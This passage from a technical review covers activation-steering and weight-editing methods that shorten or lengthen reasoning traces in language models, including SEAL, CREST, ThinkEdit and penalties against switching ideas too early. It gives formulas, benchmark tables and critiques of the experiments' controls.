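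*ReflCtrl* also differs from Zhuang and colleagues' work on the effect of noisy labels. Only 65% of the paragraphs its keyword list flagged were new reflections according to a model judge, and the list found 59% of those the judge marked. Yet the vectors built from the two sets of labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 and steered about equally well. The two findings are compatible because the judge and the keyword list both label what the model wrote, while the stability filter tests whether the model would write it again.

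CREST starts by training a probe on each attention head to tell ordinary step-by-step paragraphs from ones with keywords such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". In the distilled Qwen-1.5B model, some heads reached over 85% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues first tried subtracting a steering vector in the 7% of heads with the highest probe accuracy. In one example, the model normally took 17 steps to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It took 12 steps with the vector subtracted and 45 with it added, and the answer was right each time. Over 100 problems, the number of steps changed with the steering strength, but it hardly changed when they steered the 7% of heads with the lowest probe accuracy.

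The finished method has no strength to tune. It removes a head's component along the vector v (scaled to length 1) and then restores the original length:

x′ = (x − (x·v)v) × ‖x‖ / ‖x − (x·v)v‖

For example, if x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing the component leaves (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). With this method, the distilled Qwen-7B model used 34% fewer tokens on MATH-500, while its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%. Qwen3-30B used only about 9% fewer tokens on AIME problems, with no loss of accuracy. Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 90.0% on the 2023 AMC, another American mathematics competition, but that benchmark has 40 problems, so the gain is seven problems. Zhang and colleagues also chose to steer 38% of heads using AMC and AIME problems that appear in their results.

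Without steering, Qwen-1.5B scored 84.0% on MATH-500 when given up to 32,768 tokens. That is higher than the 78.4% it scored with Zhuang and colleagues' best vector under a 4,096-token limit, although the two groups also sampled differently.

The comparison with low-scoring heads is a useful control for the choice of heads, but not for the choice of direction. Zhang and colleagues compute CREST's vector by averaging activations over paragraphs with keywords, without subtracting the average over the other paragraphs. As the toy example in the first section showed, such an average can consist largely of an offset common to all tokens, so removing it may take away much of what those heads normally contribute. Removing a random direction from the same heads would better test whether the effect is specific to reflection.

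### Does the model backtrack, or just write "Wait"?

Most of these experiments identify reflection by its wording. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's outputs for 17 reflection terms, and "wait" accounted for about 97% of the matches. A steering vector could therefore greatly change measured reflection by making "wait" more or less likely.

At least when it suppresses reflection, steering changes more than the use of the word "Wait". If Qwen-1.5B had stopped writing the word but kept checking its work, the keyword method would have counted those checks as ordinary reasoning, and the ordinary total would have risen. *ReflCtrl* reports that on GSM8K, reflection fell from 775 tokens per problem to 113, and other reasoning also fell, from 1,141 to 636. Steering therefore removed the checking text along with a good deal of other text.

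The results for adding reflection are less convincing. At a strength of +0.48, Qwen-14B wrote nearly three times as many tokens on GSM8K and got slightly fewer problems right, though its accuracy was already 95%, which left little to correct. But on MATH-500 it wrote 75% more tokens and gained only 0.4 points, so the extra reflection rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Chang and colleagues used a better test for induced reflection, because there was always an error to correct. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B math problems with flawed worked solutions and appended one word to each solution. In one problem, John is 180 miles from home and drives 135 miles back, but the solution concludes that he is still 180 miles away. The model repeats 180 after "Answer", but subtracts and gets 45 after "Wait". Across the dataset, using "Wait" instead of "Answer" raised accuracy from 3.7% to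 36.0% for Qwen and from 15.7% to 58.7% for Gemma.

They built vectors from the activations at the appended word and added them at the same position. Steering toward reflection raised accuracy, but by less than writing the trigger word did. Steering away from reflection had a larger effect. Part of this may reflect whether the model kept writing or stopped at once, since "Answer" prompts an immediate result. The scoring also favored longer responses, because a response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Still, appending a single word, with no change to the activations, was enough to make these models find real errors, so a vector that only makes "Wait" more likely may also lead to real checking.

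*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) builds a steering vector without any backtracking text. It uses written conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1. The vector is the average activation after the assistant satisfied the rule minus the average before. Steering Qwen3-8B toward the "before" side made it more likely to backtrack on AIME problems, and steering the other way made it less likely. Steering also changed how often the model said its answer was correct. These effects can't come from averaging activations over the word "Wait". But the paper measured backtracking by counting traces with at least one phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually", so that measure still depends on wording.

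Cheng and colleagues counted how many more times the model proposes an answer, which is closer to measuring substance. They built one direction from the model's ratings of its own confidence, and another from the difference between final answer proposals and earlier ones. The second direction is close to wording, since its backtracking end gave words such as "But" and "However" when converted into tokens. The confidence direction gave words such as "flawless" and "questionable" in Olmo. Steering toward confidence from a proposal in the middle of a trace reduced the number of later proposals by an average of 6.2 in Olmo, 2.0 in Qwen3-32B and 4.4 in the distilled model. Steering away from confidence added 3.3 to 6.0. Steering therefore changed how often the model went back and reached an answer. But the wording-like direction changed the length of traces by about as much as the confidence direction,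 which again suggests that a word like "But" can set off another round of reasoning.

Even a full round of checking may not affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the probability of the model's answer through 1,704 steps flagged as empty continuation after the model had settled on an answer. The answer never changed, and in 90% of the steps its probability moved by less than 0.001. A genuine check of a correct answer would also leave it unchanged, so stability alone can't prove that a check is empty.

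Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, get around this by creating an error for the check to catch. They slightly change the numbers in the earlier steps, leave a correct verification step in place, and ask for the answer. If the model uses the check, it can recover the right answer. If it ignores the check, it follows the altered numbers. To score any step s, they also alter the step itself, and compute

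score(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the model's original final answer, C is the earlier steps, and a prime marks a version with altered numbers. The first difference is large if the answer depends on the step even when the earlier steps are intact. The second is large if the step can guide the model when the earlier steps are unreliable. On the MATH benchmark, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less, and some self-verification steps had little effect.

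Zhao and colleagues then made a steering vector from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding it to the tokens of a verification step the model had been ignoring could make the model use the step and correct the earlier error. The step's wording stayed the same, so this effect can't come from writing "Wait" more often. Researchers could use the same score to test a backtracking vector. They would induce extra checks, change the numbers before them, and see whether the model relies on those checks as much as on the ones it writes unsteered.

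## Steering experiments that shorten or lengthen reasoning

If much of a model's reflection repeats finished work, steering it away from reflection should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested this with SEAL, which uses keyword lists to sort thoughts into execution, reflection and transition.

### SEAL

Chen and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 training problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. They sorted the thoughts in these traces by keyword and recorded one activation per thought, at the paragraph break. The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

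S = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

While the model writes, they add αS, with α = 1, to the activation at paragraph breaks only. The first word of the next paragraph depends on the activation at the break, so steering acts exactly where the model either continues or writes "Wait". They steer at layer 20 in the distilled Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B models and at layer 55 in QwQ-32B-Preview. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, where "hard" means difficulty levels 4 and 5.

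| Model | Problems | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | All | 67.0%, 4,526 tokens | 78.0%, 3,154 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | Hard | 54.2%, 5,737 tokens | 68.3%, 4,086 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | All | 85.8%, 3,389 tokens | 89.4%, 2,661 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | Hard | 79.8%, 4,176 tokens | 84.0%, 3,365 tokens |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | All | 90.4%, 2,113 tokens | 91.0%, 1,716 tokens |
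| QwQ-32B-Preview | Hard | 86.6%, 2,793 tokens | 85.5%, 2,323 tokens |

Steering helped the weakest model most. The smaller models made large gains, but QwQ-32B-Preview's score on the hard problems fell by 1.1 points, a difference of only about three problems.

Chen and colleagues also steered Qwen-7B away from one type of thought at a time. Steering away from reflection alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 88.6%, and steering away from transitions alone raised it to 87.8%. Steering away from execution lowered it to 65.0%. The benefit therefore depends on which type of thought the model is steered away from, though a random vector of the same length would be a stricter control.

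The vector built from math traces also raised Qwen-7B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 Python problems, from 44.5% to 51.7%. A vector built from coding traces did slightly worse, at 49.0%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the math problems are more varied and so give a more general vector.

### How much of the gain comes from ending loops

Greedy decoding makes SEAL look better than it is because it makes the rechecking loops described earlier more likely, and steering away from reflection can end those loops. Sampling can end them too. Without any steering, switching from greedy decoding to sampling raises the Qwen-1.5B model's accuracy by 12.9 points, more than steering adds under greedy decoding.

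In an appendix, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with sampling and averaged three runs. The next table compares the effect of steering under the two kinds of decoding.

| Model and benchmark | Greedy: accuracy | Sampled: accuracy | Greedy: tokens | Sampled: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | +11.0 points | +1.7 points | −30% | −26% |
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | +3.6 points | +1.6 points | −21% | −19% |
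| Qwen-1.5B, LiveCodeBench | +10.0 points | +2.6 points | −16% | −15% |
| Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | +7.2 points | +6.6 points | −13% | −11% |

About 85% of SEAL's accuracy gain for Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 disappears when the model uses sampling instead of greedy decoding, but most of the token saving remains. SEAL's 11-point gain therefore seems to come mostly from fixing traces that get stuck under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the usual way to run these models, steering still shortens the reasoning and slightly improves accuracy.

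Loops don't explain all of the gains, since Qwen-7B kept nearly all of its gain on coding problems, and QwQ-32B gained 6.6 points there with sampling. Coding traces are long, averaging over 6,600 tokens in the unsteered Qwen-7B, so some of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit, as in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments. Reflection may also do more harm in coding than in math.

### Concise against verbose solutions

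SEAL shortens reasoning indirectly, by reducing particular kinds of thought. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) built a vector for length itself. For each of 50 problems, they collected a verbose solution from the reasoning model and a concise one from GPT-4o, prompted to use mostly mathematics and little English. For a problem about adding three quadratic functions, the verbose solution took 603 tokens and the concise one 251. They fed both solutions to the reasoning model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and averaged the differences across problems. They then added the resulting vector at every token the model generated.

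The reductions were much larger than SEAL's. On MATH-500, the distilled Qwen-7B model's token count fell from 3,984 to 1,543, while its accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.0%. QwQ-32B's token count fell from 4,508 to 2,222, and its accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2%. These results used sampling, so loops from greedy decoding can't explain them. But Azizi and colleagues' table lists SEAL at 89.4% and 2,661 tokens for Qwen-7B, the same figures that Chen and colleagues report for greedy decoding, so the comparison with SEAL seems to mix sampling and greedy decoding.

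GPT-4o wrote all the concise solutions and the reasoning model wrote all the verbose ones, so the vector may capture differences in the two models' writing and formatting as well as length. That matters little for saving tokens, but it weakens the claim that the model has a "verbosity" direction of its own. The vector transfers between benchmarks. Vectors built separately from MATH-500 and GSM8K had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and the GSM8K vector cut Qwen-7B's tokens on MATH-500 to 1,631 with 88.8% accuracy. This also eases the concern that the 50 MATH-500 problems used to build the vector overlap with the test.

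Azizi and colleagues chose the steering strength by limiting how much it could change the model's next-token probabilities. Let Δz be the change in the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. They show that

KL ≤ ¼ ‖Δz‖²

If the logits change at rate a per unit of steering strength, then ‖Δz‖ is roughly αa for small α. Keeping the KL divergence below a limit ε therefore requires roughly

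α ≤ 2√ε / a

They set ε to 0.001, so a vector with a = 0.2 would get a maximum strength of about 0.32. The full formula lowers this maximum further to allow for curvature.

The formula for the limit is better treated as a sensible way to pick a starting strength than as a guarantee. The derivation covers a single edited activation, but during generation the model also attends to the edited activations of all earlier tokens. Azizi and colleagues estimated a from the median of 50 activations, so some tokens will exceed the limit. Small shifts also add up over a thousand tokens, and they must for the trace to shrink by half. In a sweep on Qwen-7B, the strength the formula gave was close to the point where accuracy began to fall.

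In a later version of the paper, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) replace the average difference with a vector learned from 100 pairs. They report up to 69.4% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, on benchmarks that now include coding.

### Fast and slow thinking

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, got both kinds of trace from the same model to avoid the difference in authorship. They noticed that the distilled Qwen-7B's shortest traces on MATH-500 tended to begin with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing traces to begin with "To" made them 5.4 times shorter on average across four benchmarks, but the model kept only 60% of its accuracy. They then paired fast traces produced this way with ordinary slow ones, using training problems from MATH.

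The researchers found the direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA first subtracts the average, which can remove the direction the vectors share. Suppose the fast-minus-slow differences are (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves only the second number, so PCA would return the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues therefore reversed the signs of half the differences. Reversing the last two gives (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, −1) and (−4, 1), which average to zero and vary mostly along the first number, so PCA returns the shared direction.

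Steering toward fast thinking shortened traces and lowered accuracy, but it lowered accuracy less than cutting traces off at the same length and forcing an answer. Steering toward slow thinking lengthened traces and raised average accuracy across models and benchmarks by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 points at three increasing strengths. Each question had eight sampled responses of up to 32,768 tokens.

These small gains contrast with *ReflCtrl*, where extra reflection added many tokens but almost no accuracy. Lin and colleagues included harder benchmarks, such as AIME 2024, which leave more errors to fix. Their accuracy rose and then dipped as they steered more strongly toward longer reasoning. Unlike Azizi and colleagues, they found that shortening traces reduced accuracy. The concise solutions in Azizi and colleagues' pairs still contain the whole derivation, while Lin and colleagues' fast traces come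 from a mode in which the model is much less accurate.

### Removing noise and shared activity from the direction

A steering vector averaged from a limited number of traces contains some error in each of its thousands of dimensions. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction captures much of the tendency to overthink. According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), they then located overthinking on a low-dimensional manifold, a small part of the activation space, and projected the steering vector onto it. For example, if activations vary mostly in the first two of three dimensions, projection turns a steering vector of (3, 1, 2) into (3, 1, 0). The third number was probably noise, and adding it would push activations toward values they rarely take.

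Huang and colleagues report that steering DeepSeek's distilled models reduced token use by up to 71%, while maintaining or improving accuracy on several math benchmarks. They also report consistent reductions on coding and knowledge questions.

Zhuang and colleagues' content projection removes the main directions of variation instead of keeping them, but they computed those directions from the questions alone.

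Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, combined both ideas. They started with the average activation over reflective text minus the average over other reasoning, and used PCA to keep only its main components. They then removed whatever part of the result pointed along μ, the average of all the activations, scaled to length 1:

d = v − (v·μ)μ

Hu and colleagues call μ a "general-reasoning direction". That is a generous name, because μ is also the offset shared by all tokens that the toy example in the first section illustrated, and they acknowledge that it is only a rough stand-in for general reasoning. During generation they shrink the activation's component along d, which they first scale to length 1:

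h′ = h − (1 − α)(d·h)d

Setting α = 1 leaves h unchanged, and setting α = 0 removes its component along d. For example, with h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and α = 0.7, the result is (2.1, 4).

The original direction's overlap with μ was only about 0.03, but leaving μ in raised token savings from 20.9% to 43.4% and lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. This is probably because the shared offset is so large. For example, suppose an activation is (100, 5), where the first number is the offset, and the direction is (0.2, 0.98). The component along that direction is about 25, and 20 of it comes from the offset. So when a method removes components along a direction that overlaps slightly with μ, most of what it removes comes from the offset. This supports the earlier concern about CREST's uncorrected average.

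Hu and colleagues also tested each layer separately and kept 14 of 44 in Qwen3-30B, the ones where stronger steering steadily reduced reflection without making the output collapse. On MATH-500, the finished method cut tokens by 21.8%, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. It cut tokens by 23.4% on the 350 problems they had not used to build the method. On GPQA Diamond, it cut tokens by 21.0%, and accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.4%.

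They had picked α = 0.7 after seeing results, so they also ran a test on 500 new math problems with every setting fixed in advance. Tokens fell by 21.0% and accuracy by 0.6 points. Given the uncertainty, the accuracy loss could be as large as 1.7 points, so the test confirmed the reduction in tokens but not that accuracy stays within one point.

### Putting a length direction into the weights

Steering normally requires software that edits activations every time the model runs. Researchers have also changed the weights so that the model produces the edited activations by itself.

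In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) tried to prevent overly short reasoning traces after noticing that DeepSeek's distilled models were unusually inaccurate on some of their shortest ones. They averaged activations over GSM8K traces longer than 1,000 tokens, subtracted the average over traces shorter than 100, and steered along the difference at every layer. Steering toward short traces lowered accuracy in all three models. Steering toward long ones raised Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points but lowered Qwen-1.5B's by about the same amount. On the hardest MATH problems, longer reasoning gave no clear benefit.

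Sun and colleagues' finding that shortening always hurts may differ from Azizi and colleagues' results because the two vectors come from different kinds of short traces. Sun and colleagues used traces under 100 tokens, which often skip the reasoning, while Azizi and colleagues used concise GPT-4o solutions that keep all the steps. Sun and colleagues' long and short traces also come from different problems, so their vector may partly reflect difficulty.

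To change the weights, they found the 2% of attention heads that push most strongly toward short reasoning. If W is the matrix through which such a head writes to the residual stream, and v is the length direction scaled to length 1, they replaced W with

W(I − vvᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. After this change the head can no longer write anything along v, toward either short or long reasoning. The edit changes 0.1% of the model's parameters.

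Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.3% to 89.0% in Llama-8B and from 90.8% to 93.5% in Qwen-14B. On MATH-500 it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in the three models. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.43 points across three models and five benchmarks, but nearly half of that comes from Qwen-1.5B's rise from 68.5% to 86.2% on elementary multiple-choice math. The unedited model sometimes gave a direct answer instead of choosing an option, so part of this gain comes from following the format. The edit lengthened the shortest traces, but average length over all responses changed by only +3.5%, +3.6% and −6.7% in the three models.

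#### Why training on a direction can corrupt the rest of the activation

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) wanted the distilled Qwen-7B model to stop reasoning once it could answer. To build a steering direction, they found the point in each correct trace where the model's probability for the first token of the right answer reached 0.9 and stayed there. They then subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it.

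Adding the vector at layer 18, scaled to 10% of the average activation's length, made traces 31% shorter but reduced accuracy from 72% to about 56%. The vector made the model stop, but not at the right time. To find the right time, Jayabahu and Adeleke cut each training trace at various points and made the model answer immediately. They used the earliest point at which it answered correctly as the target for stopping. Finding that point requires knowing the answer, so this target is only available during training.

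They trained small additions to the weights of layers 0 to 18 and left the later layers unchanged. Their first approach rewarded the model for having a large component along the halt direction after the target point. This backfired. In the strongest version, traces became 43% longer, accuracy fell to 57%, and the model stopped writing the marker that ends its reasoning.

A toy example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the halt direction is (1, 0), a natural activation is (1, 4), and steering would change it to (3, 4). A training objective that depends only on the first number is met equally well by (3, 4), (3, 9) and (3, −2). The later layers still use the second number, so changing it disturbs everything they compute, an effect Jayabahu and Adeleke call off-axis corruption.

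Their solution was to train the model to reproduce the whole steered activation:

h* = h + s·c·u

Here h is what the original model would have produced, u is the halt direction, c is the size of the push, and s rises to 1 at the target point. In the toy example, only (3, 4) now counts as correct. This worked after training on just 24 problems.

| Benchmark | Original model | With the halt trained in | Token change |
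|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.4%, 3,101 tokens | 93.0%, 2,495 tokens | −20% |
| AMC | 81.3%, 6,280 tokens | 82.2%, 4,760 tokens | −24% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2%, 10,413 tokens | 49.2%, 7,898 tokens | −24% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8%, 10,808 tokens | 38.5%, 8,376 tokens | −22% |

Several measurements support the explanation. In every version trained on the single number, activations drifted further off-axis, relative to their movement along the halt direction, than in any version trained on the whole activation. More drift was also associated with worse behavior, although the drift stayed within the normal range of the original model's activations. Jayabahu and Adeleke tested the explanation by adding a penalty for off-axis drift to the failed method, but the penalty also stopped the activations from moving along the halt direction. Off-axis corruption is a plausible cause, but this test couldn't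 confirm it.

The paper includes direction controls, which many steering papers lack. The halt vector made AMC traces 24% shorter, while training a push of the same size along a random direction made them 3% longer and using the value axis from Jiang and colleagues' work made them 2% shorter. Jayabahu and Adeleke don't claim to beat reinforcement learning with a length penalty. They also found that training on more data weakened the halt vector's effect, with one run on 150 problems cutting tokens by only 0.2%.

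In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used steering to produce training data. They steered each model toward shorter traces on GSM8K, kept the traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned the same model on them, starting with mildly shortened traces and gradually adding shorter ones. For the distilled Qwen-7B, the average token count over four math benchmarks fell by 16%, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.3%. Fine-tuning on only the shortest traces typically reduced accuracy much more.

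### Hard problems and newer models

The table below lists results from sampling, plus one row from greedy decoding for comparison. It gives changes relative to each experiment's own unsteered or unedited model.

| Experiment | Model | Benchmark | Decoding | Tokens | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Distilled Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | Greedy | −30% | +11.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Distilled Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | Sampled | −26% | +1.7 |
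| Chen and colleagues | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | Sampled | −13% | +1.4 |
| Azizi and colleagues | Distilled Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | Sampled | −61% | +0.2 |
| Azizi and colleagues | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | Sampled | −51% | +0.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | MATH-500 | Sampled | −22% | −0.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | GPQA Diamond | Sampled | −21% | −1.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | Sampled | −7% | −0.4 |
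| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPQA Diamond | Sampled | −10% | −1.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | GPQA Diamond | Sampled | −16% | −2.1 |
| Jayabahu and Adeleke | Distilled Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | Sampled | −24% | −2.0 |
| Jayabahu and Adeleke | Distilled Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | Sampled | −22% | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, steering can usually save tokens without lowering accuracy. Good models already solve over 90% of these problems, and much of what they write comes after they have reached the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three of Hu and colleagues' models lost 1.5 to 2.1 points. That is only three or four questions per model, too few to be sure of a loss in any one model, but accuracy fell in all three. *ReflCtrl*'s losses on medium-difficulty problems also fit this pattern.

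On AIME, much of the saving may come from traces that would never have finished. The original Qwen-7B model reached Jayabahu and Adeleke's limit of about 16,000 tokens on 31 to 38% of attempts, and the trained version did so on 6 to 9%. If a quarter of all attempts stopped at 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000, that would save an average of 2,000 tokens per attempt, most of the 2,515 saved on AIME 2024. Accuracy barely changed, so most of these attempts were probably failing anyway. The saving is still useful, because traces that never finish use the most tokens.

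Long traces also seem harder to compress. Hu and colleagues found that steering shortened a trace by a smaller percentage the longer it was to begin with. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the reduction was 31% on GSM8K and 13% on AIME 2024. A hard problem needs more steps that steering can't remove without losing the correct answer.

Results are uneven on the Qwen 3 family, the newest models in these experiments. Steering cut Qwen3-30B's tokens by about a fifth, but Qwen3-8B's by less than a tenth. Hu and colleagues also reran two earlier methods at their default settings. ReflCtrl cut Qwen3-30B's tokens on MATH-500 by 13.9% and lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point, but it made Qwen3-8B's traces 2.4% longer. CREST made Qwen3-30B's traces 8.0% longer. Tuning the two methods for these models might help, but one can't assume that a vector recipe that worked on DeepSeek's distilled models will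 work unchanged on another family.

The results for QwQ-32B are better evidence that token savings aren't limited to distilled models. Three groups cut the number of tokens it used on MATH-500, by 13%, 26% and 51%. However, its unsteered score was 91.1% for Chen and colleagues, 93.8% for Azizi and colleagues and only 75.6% for Hu and colleagues, who may have been stricter about answer format. Such differences make it risky to rank the methods by comparing numbers across papers.

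### What happens at high strength

Savings don't keep growing with steering strength. Chen and colleagues could suppress more reflection by raising α, but accuracy didn't always improve. Hu and colleagues found that on MATH-500, removing the whole reflection component used more tokens than removing 70% of it:

| Share of the component removed | Tokens | Accuracy | Traces that collapsed into repetition |
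|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,679 | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 3,657 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 3,292 | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 3,439 | 93.5% | 1.1% |

Steering harder toward brevity can make a trace longer, partly because the model can start repeating itself. Du and colleagues saw the same failure when they steered too strongly or at too many layers, and they found no setting that suited every model.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the effect of steering strength in more detail, using four ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As strength increased, the median response from Qwen2.5-7B at first grew gradually, from 203 to 258 tokens. Beyond a certain strength, responses ran on to the 2,048-token limit. Shortening had a much narrower range. The models gave responses 12 to 30% shorter at best, and slightly stronger steering made them return nothing.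 An average that excludes failed responses would hide this, so Bhandari and Wade recommend tracking the failure rate at every strength. They used only about ten prompts per setting. Their models also write much less than reasoning models do, so a reasoning model may tolerate more shortening, as Azizi and colleagues' savings of over 60% suggest.

A fixed push also does not adapt to what the model is doing. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that pushing activations away from overthinking, with no target to stop at, risks causing underthinking, in which the model abandons a promising line of thought too early. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* replaces the single vector with a learned transformation whose push depends on the current activation. Lin and colleagues kept a single vector but varied its strength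 within each trace. They estimated the difficulty of each stretch from how much the model's early-layer predictions differed from its final ones, then steered toward fast thinking on easy stretches and slow thinking on hard ones. On average, this raised accuracy by 1.3 points and used 8.6% fewer tokens. Most fixed vectors save more tokens, but this method also brought a gain on hard benchmarks.

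## Interventions against switching ideas too early

Most of the methods so far treat reflection and switching as waste, but a model can also miss the right answer by dropping a good idea too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In one of their examples, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought on a single problem. The first could have led to the answer, but the model dropped it and ended with a guess.

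Underthinking can look just like overthinking, since both produce long traces full of "Alternatively". But an overthinking model already has its answer, while an underthinking model has abandoned an approach that could have led to the answer.

### How often models abandon a good idea

Wang and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard math and science problems. On average, wrong answers contained 418% more switches between ideas than right ones and used 225% more tokens. As with the earlier length comparisons, difficulty could explain this, because a model will try many approaches on a problem it can't solve.

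The researchers therefore checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the correct answer. They used Llama-3.3-70B to split each trace wherever the approach really changed. They then gave two of DeepSeek's distilled models the problem, one thought and the correct answer, and had each model rate its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer, from 0 to 2. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it a 2. By this measure, over 70% of incorrect responses contained at least one correct thought, often an early one.

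That figure may be too high. Wang and colleagues tested the rating method on the final thoughts of 90 traces, and it wrongly approved 18% of the incorrect ones. A long trace offers many chances for this mistake. If a trace has ten thoughts, all of them bad, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval is

1 − 0.818¹⁰ ≈ 0.87

Errors within one trace are probably correlated, which would lower this number, but a trace with no good ideas could still easily count as underthinking. The raters are also strong at math, so a high rating may partly reflect their own ability to solve the problem.

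The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after the first correct thought:

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong answers, Tᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If no thought is correct, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the answer adds nothing to the score. In the trace with 25 thoughts, the first thought ended at token 411 of 7,681, which gives 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946.

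More accurate models don't always score lower. R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on both AIME 2024 and the hardest MATH-500 problems, but it scored lower on AIME (0.37 to 0.65) and higher on MATH-500 (0.65 to 0.58). The score is also sensitive to raters' mistakes, because one false approval near the start of a long trace gives a value close to 1.

### Penalizing the words that start a switch

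Wang and colleagues' remedy makes switching words less likely for a while after each new thought begins. It works on the logits and leaves the activations alone. If z is the logit of token v at position t, the new logit is

z′ = z − α if v is a switching token and t < Ψ + β, and z′ = z otherwise

The switching tokens are the tokens that make up words such as "alternatively", and Ψ is the position where the current thought began. The strength α sets how much less likely a switch becomes, and the duration β sets how many tokens the penalty lasts.

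Suppose a paragraph can begin with only three words: "Alternatively" with logit 2, "So" with logit 2 and "Then" with logit 1. The probability of each word is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all three, so

P("Alternatively") = 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 42%

With α = 3, the logit of "Alternatively" falls to −1, and

P("Alternatively") = 0.37 / (0.37 + 7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 3.5%

The model can still switch. If this choice comes up at ten paragraph breaks before the penalty ends, the model has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.965¹⁰) of switching at least once. Without the penalty, it would almost certainly switch.

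Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600 using AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. The exact values seem to matter little, since accuracy in their search varied between 35.2% and 39.8% with no steady trend. Even α = 20, which practically bans the words, gave 38.0% to 39.4%. The main results average 32 samples per problem.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Switching tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
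| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, level 5 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but the largest gain came with the smallest drop in switching, which is odd if less switching caused the gains. Delaying a switch may matter more than preventing it, though these numbers aren't enough to tell.

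The gains were also smaller when another group tried the penalty. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own training method on four models. Averaged over four benchmarks, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.05 to 1.75 points and changed token use by at most about 1%. On AIME 2024, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62.1% to 58.3%.

### Going back to an abandoned idea

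The penalty discourages leaving a bad idea as much as leaving a good one. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene only when the model abandons a promising idea. The software watches for cues such as "Alternatively", then uses a process reward model, a separate model trained to score reasoning steps, to rate the preceding thought. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch and adds a prompt at the end of the earlier thought that calls the idea promising and asks for deeper exploration. It does this at most three times per problem.

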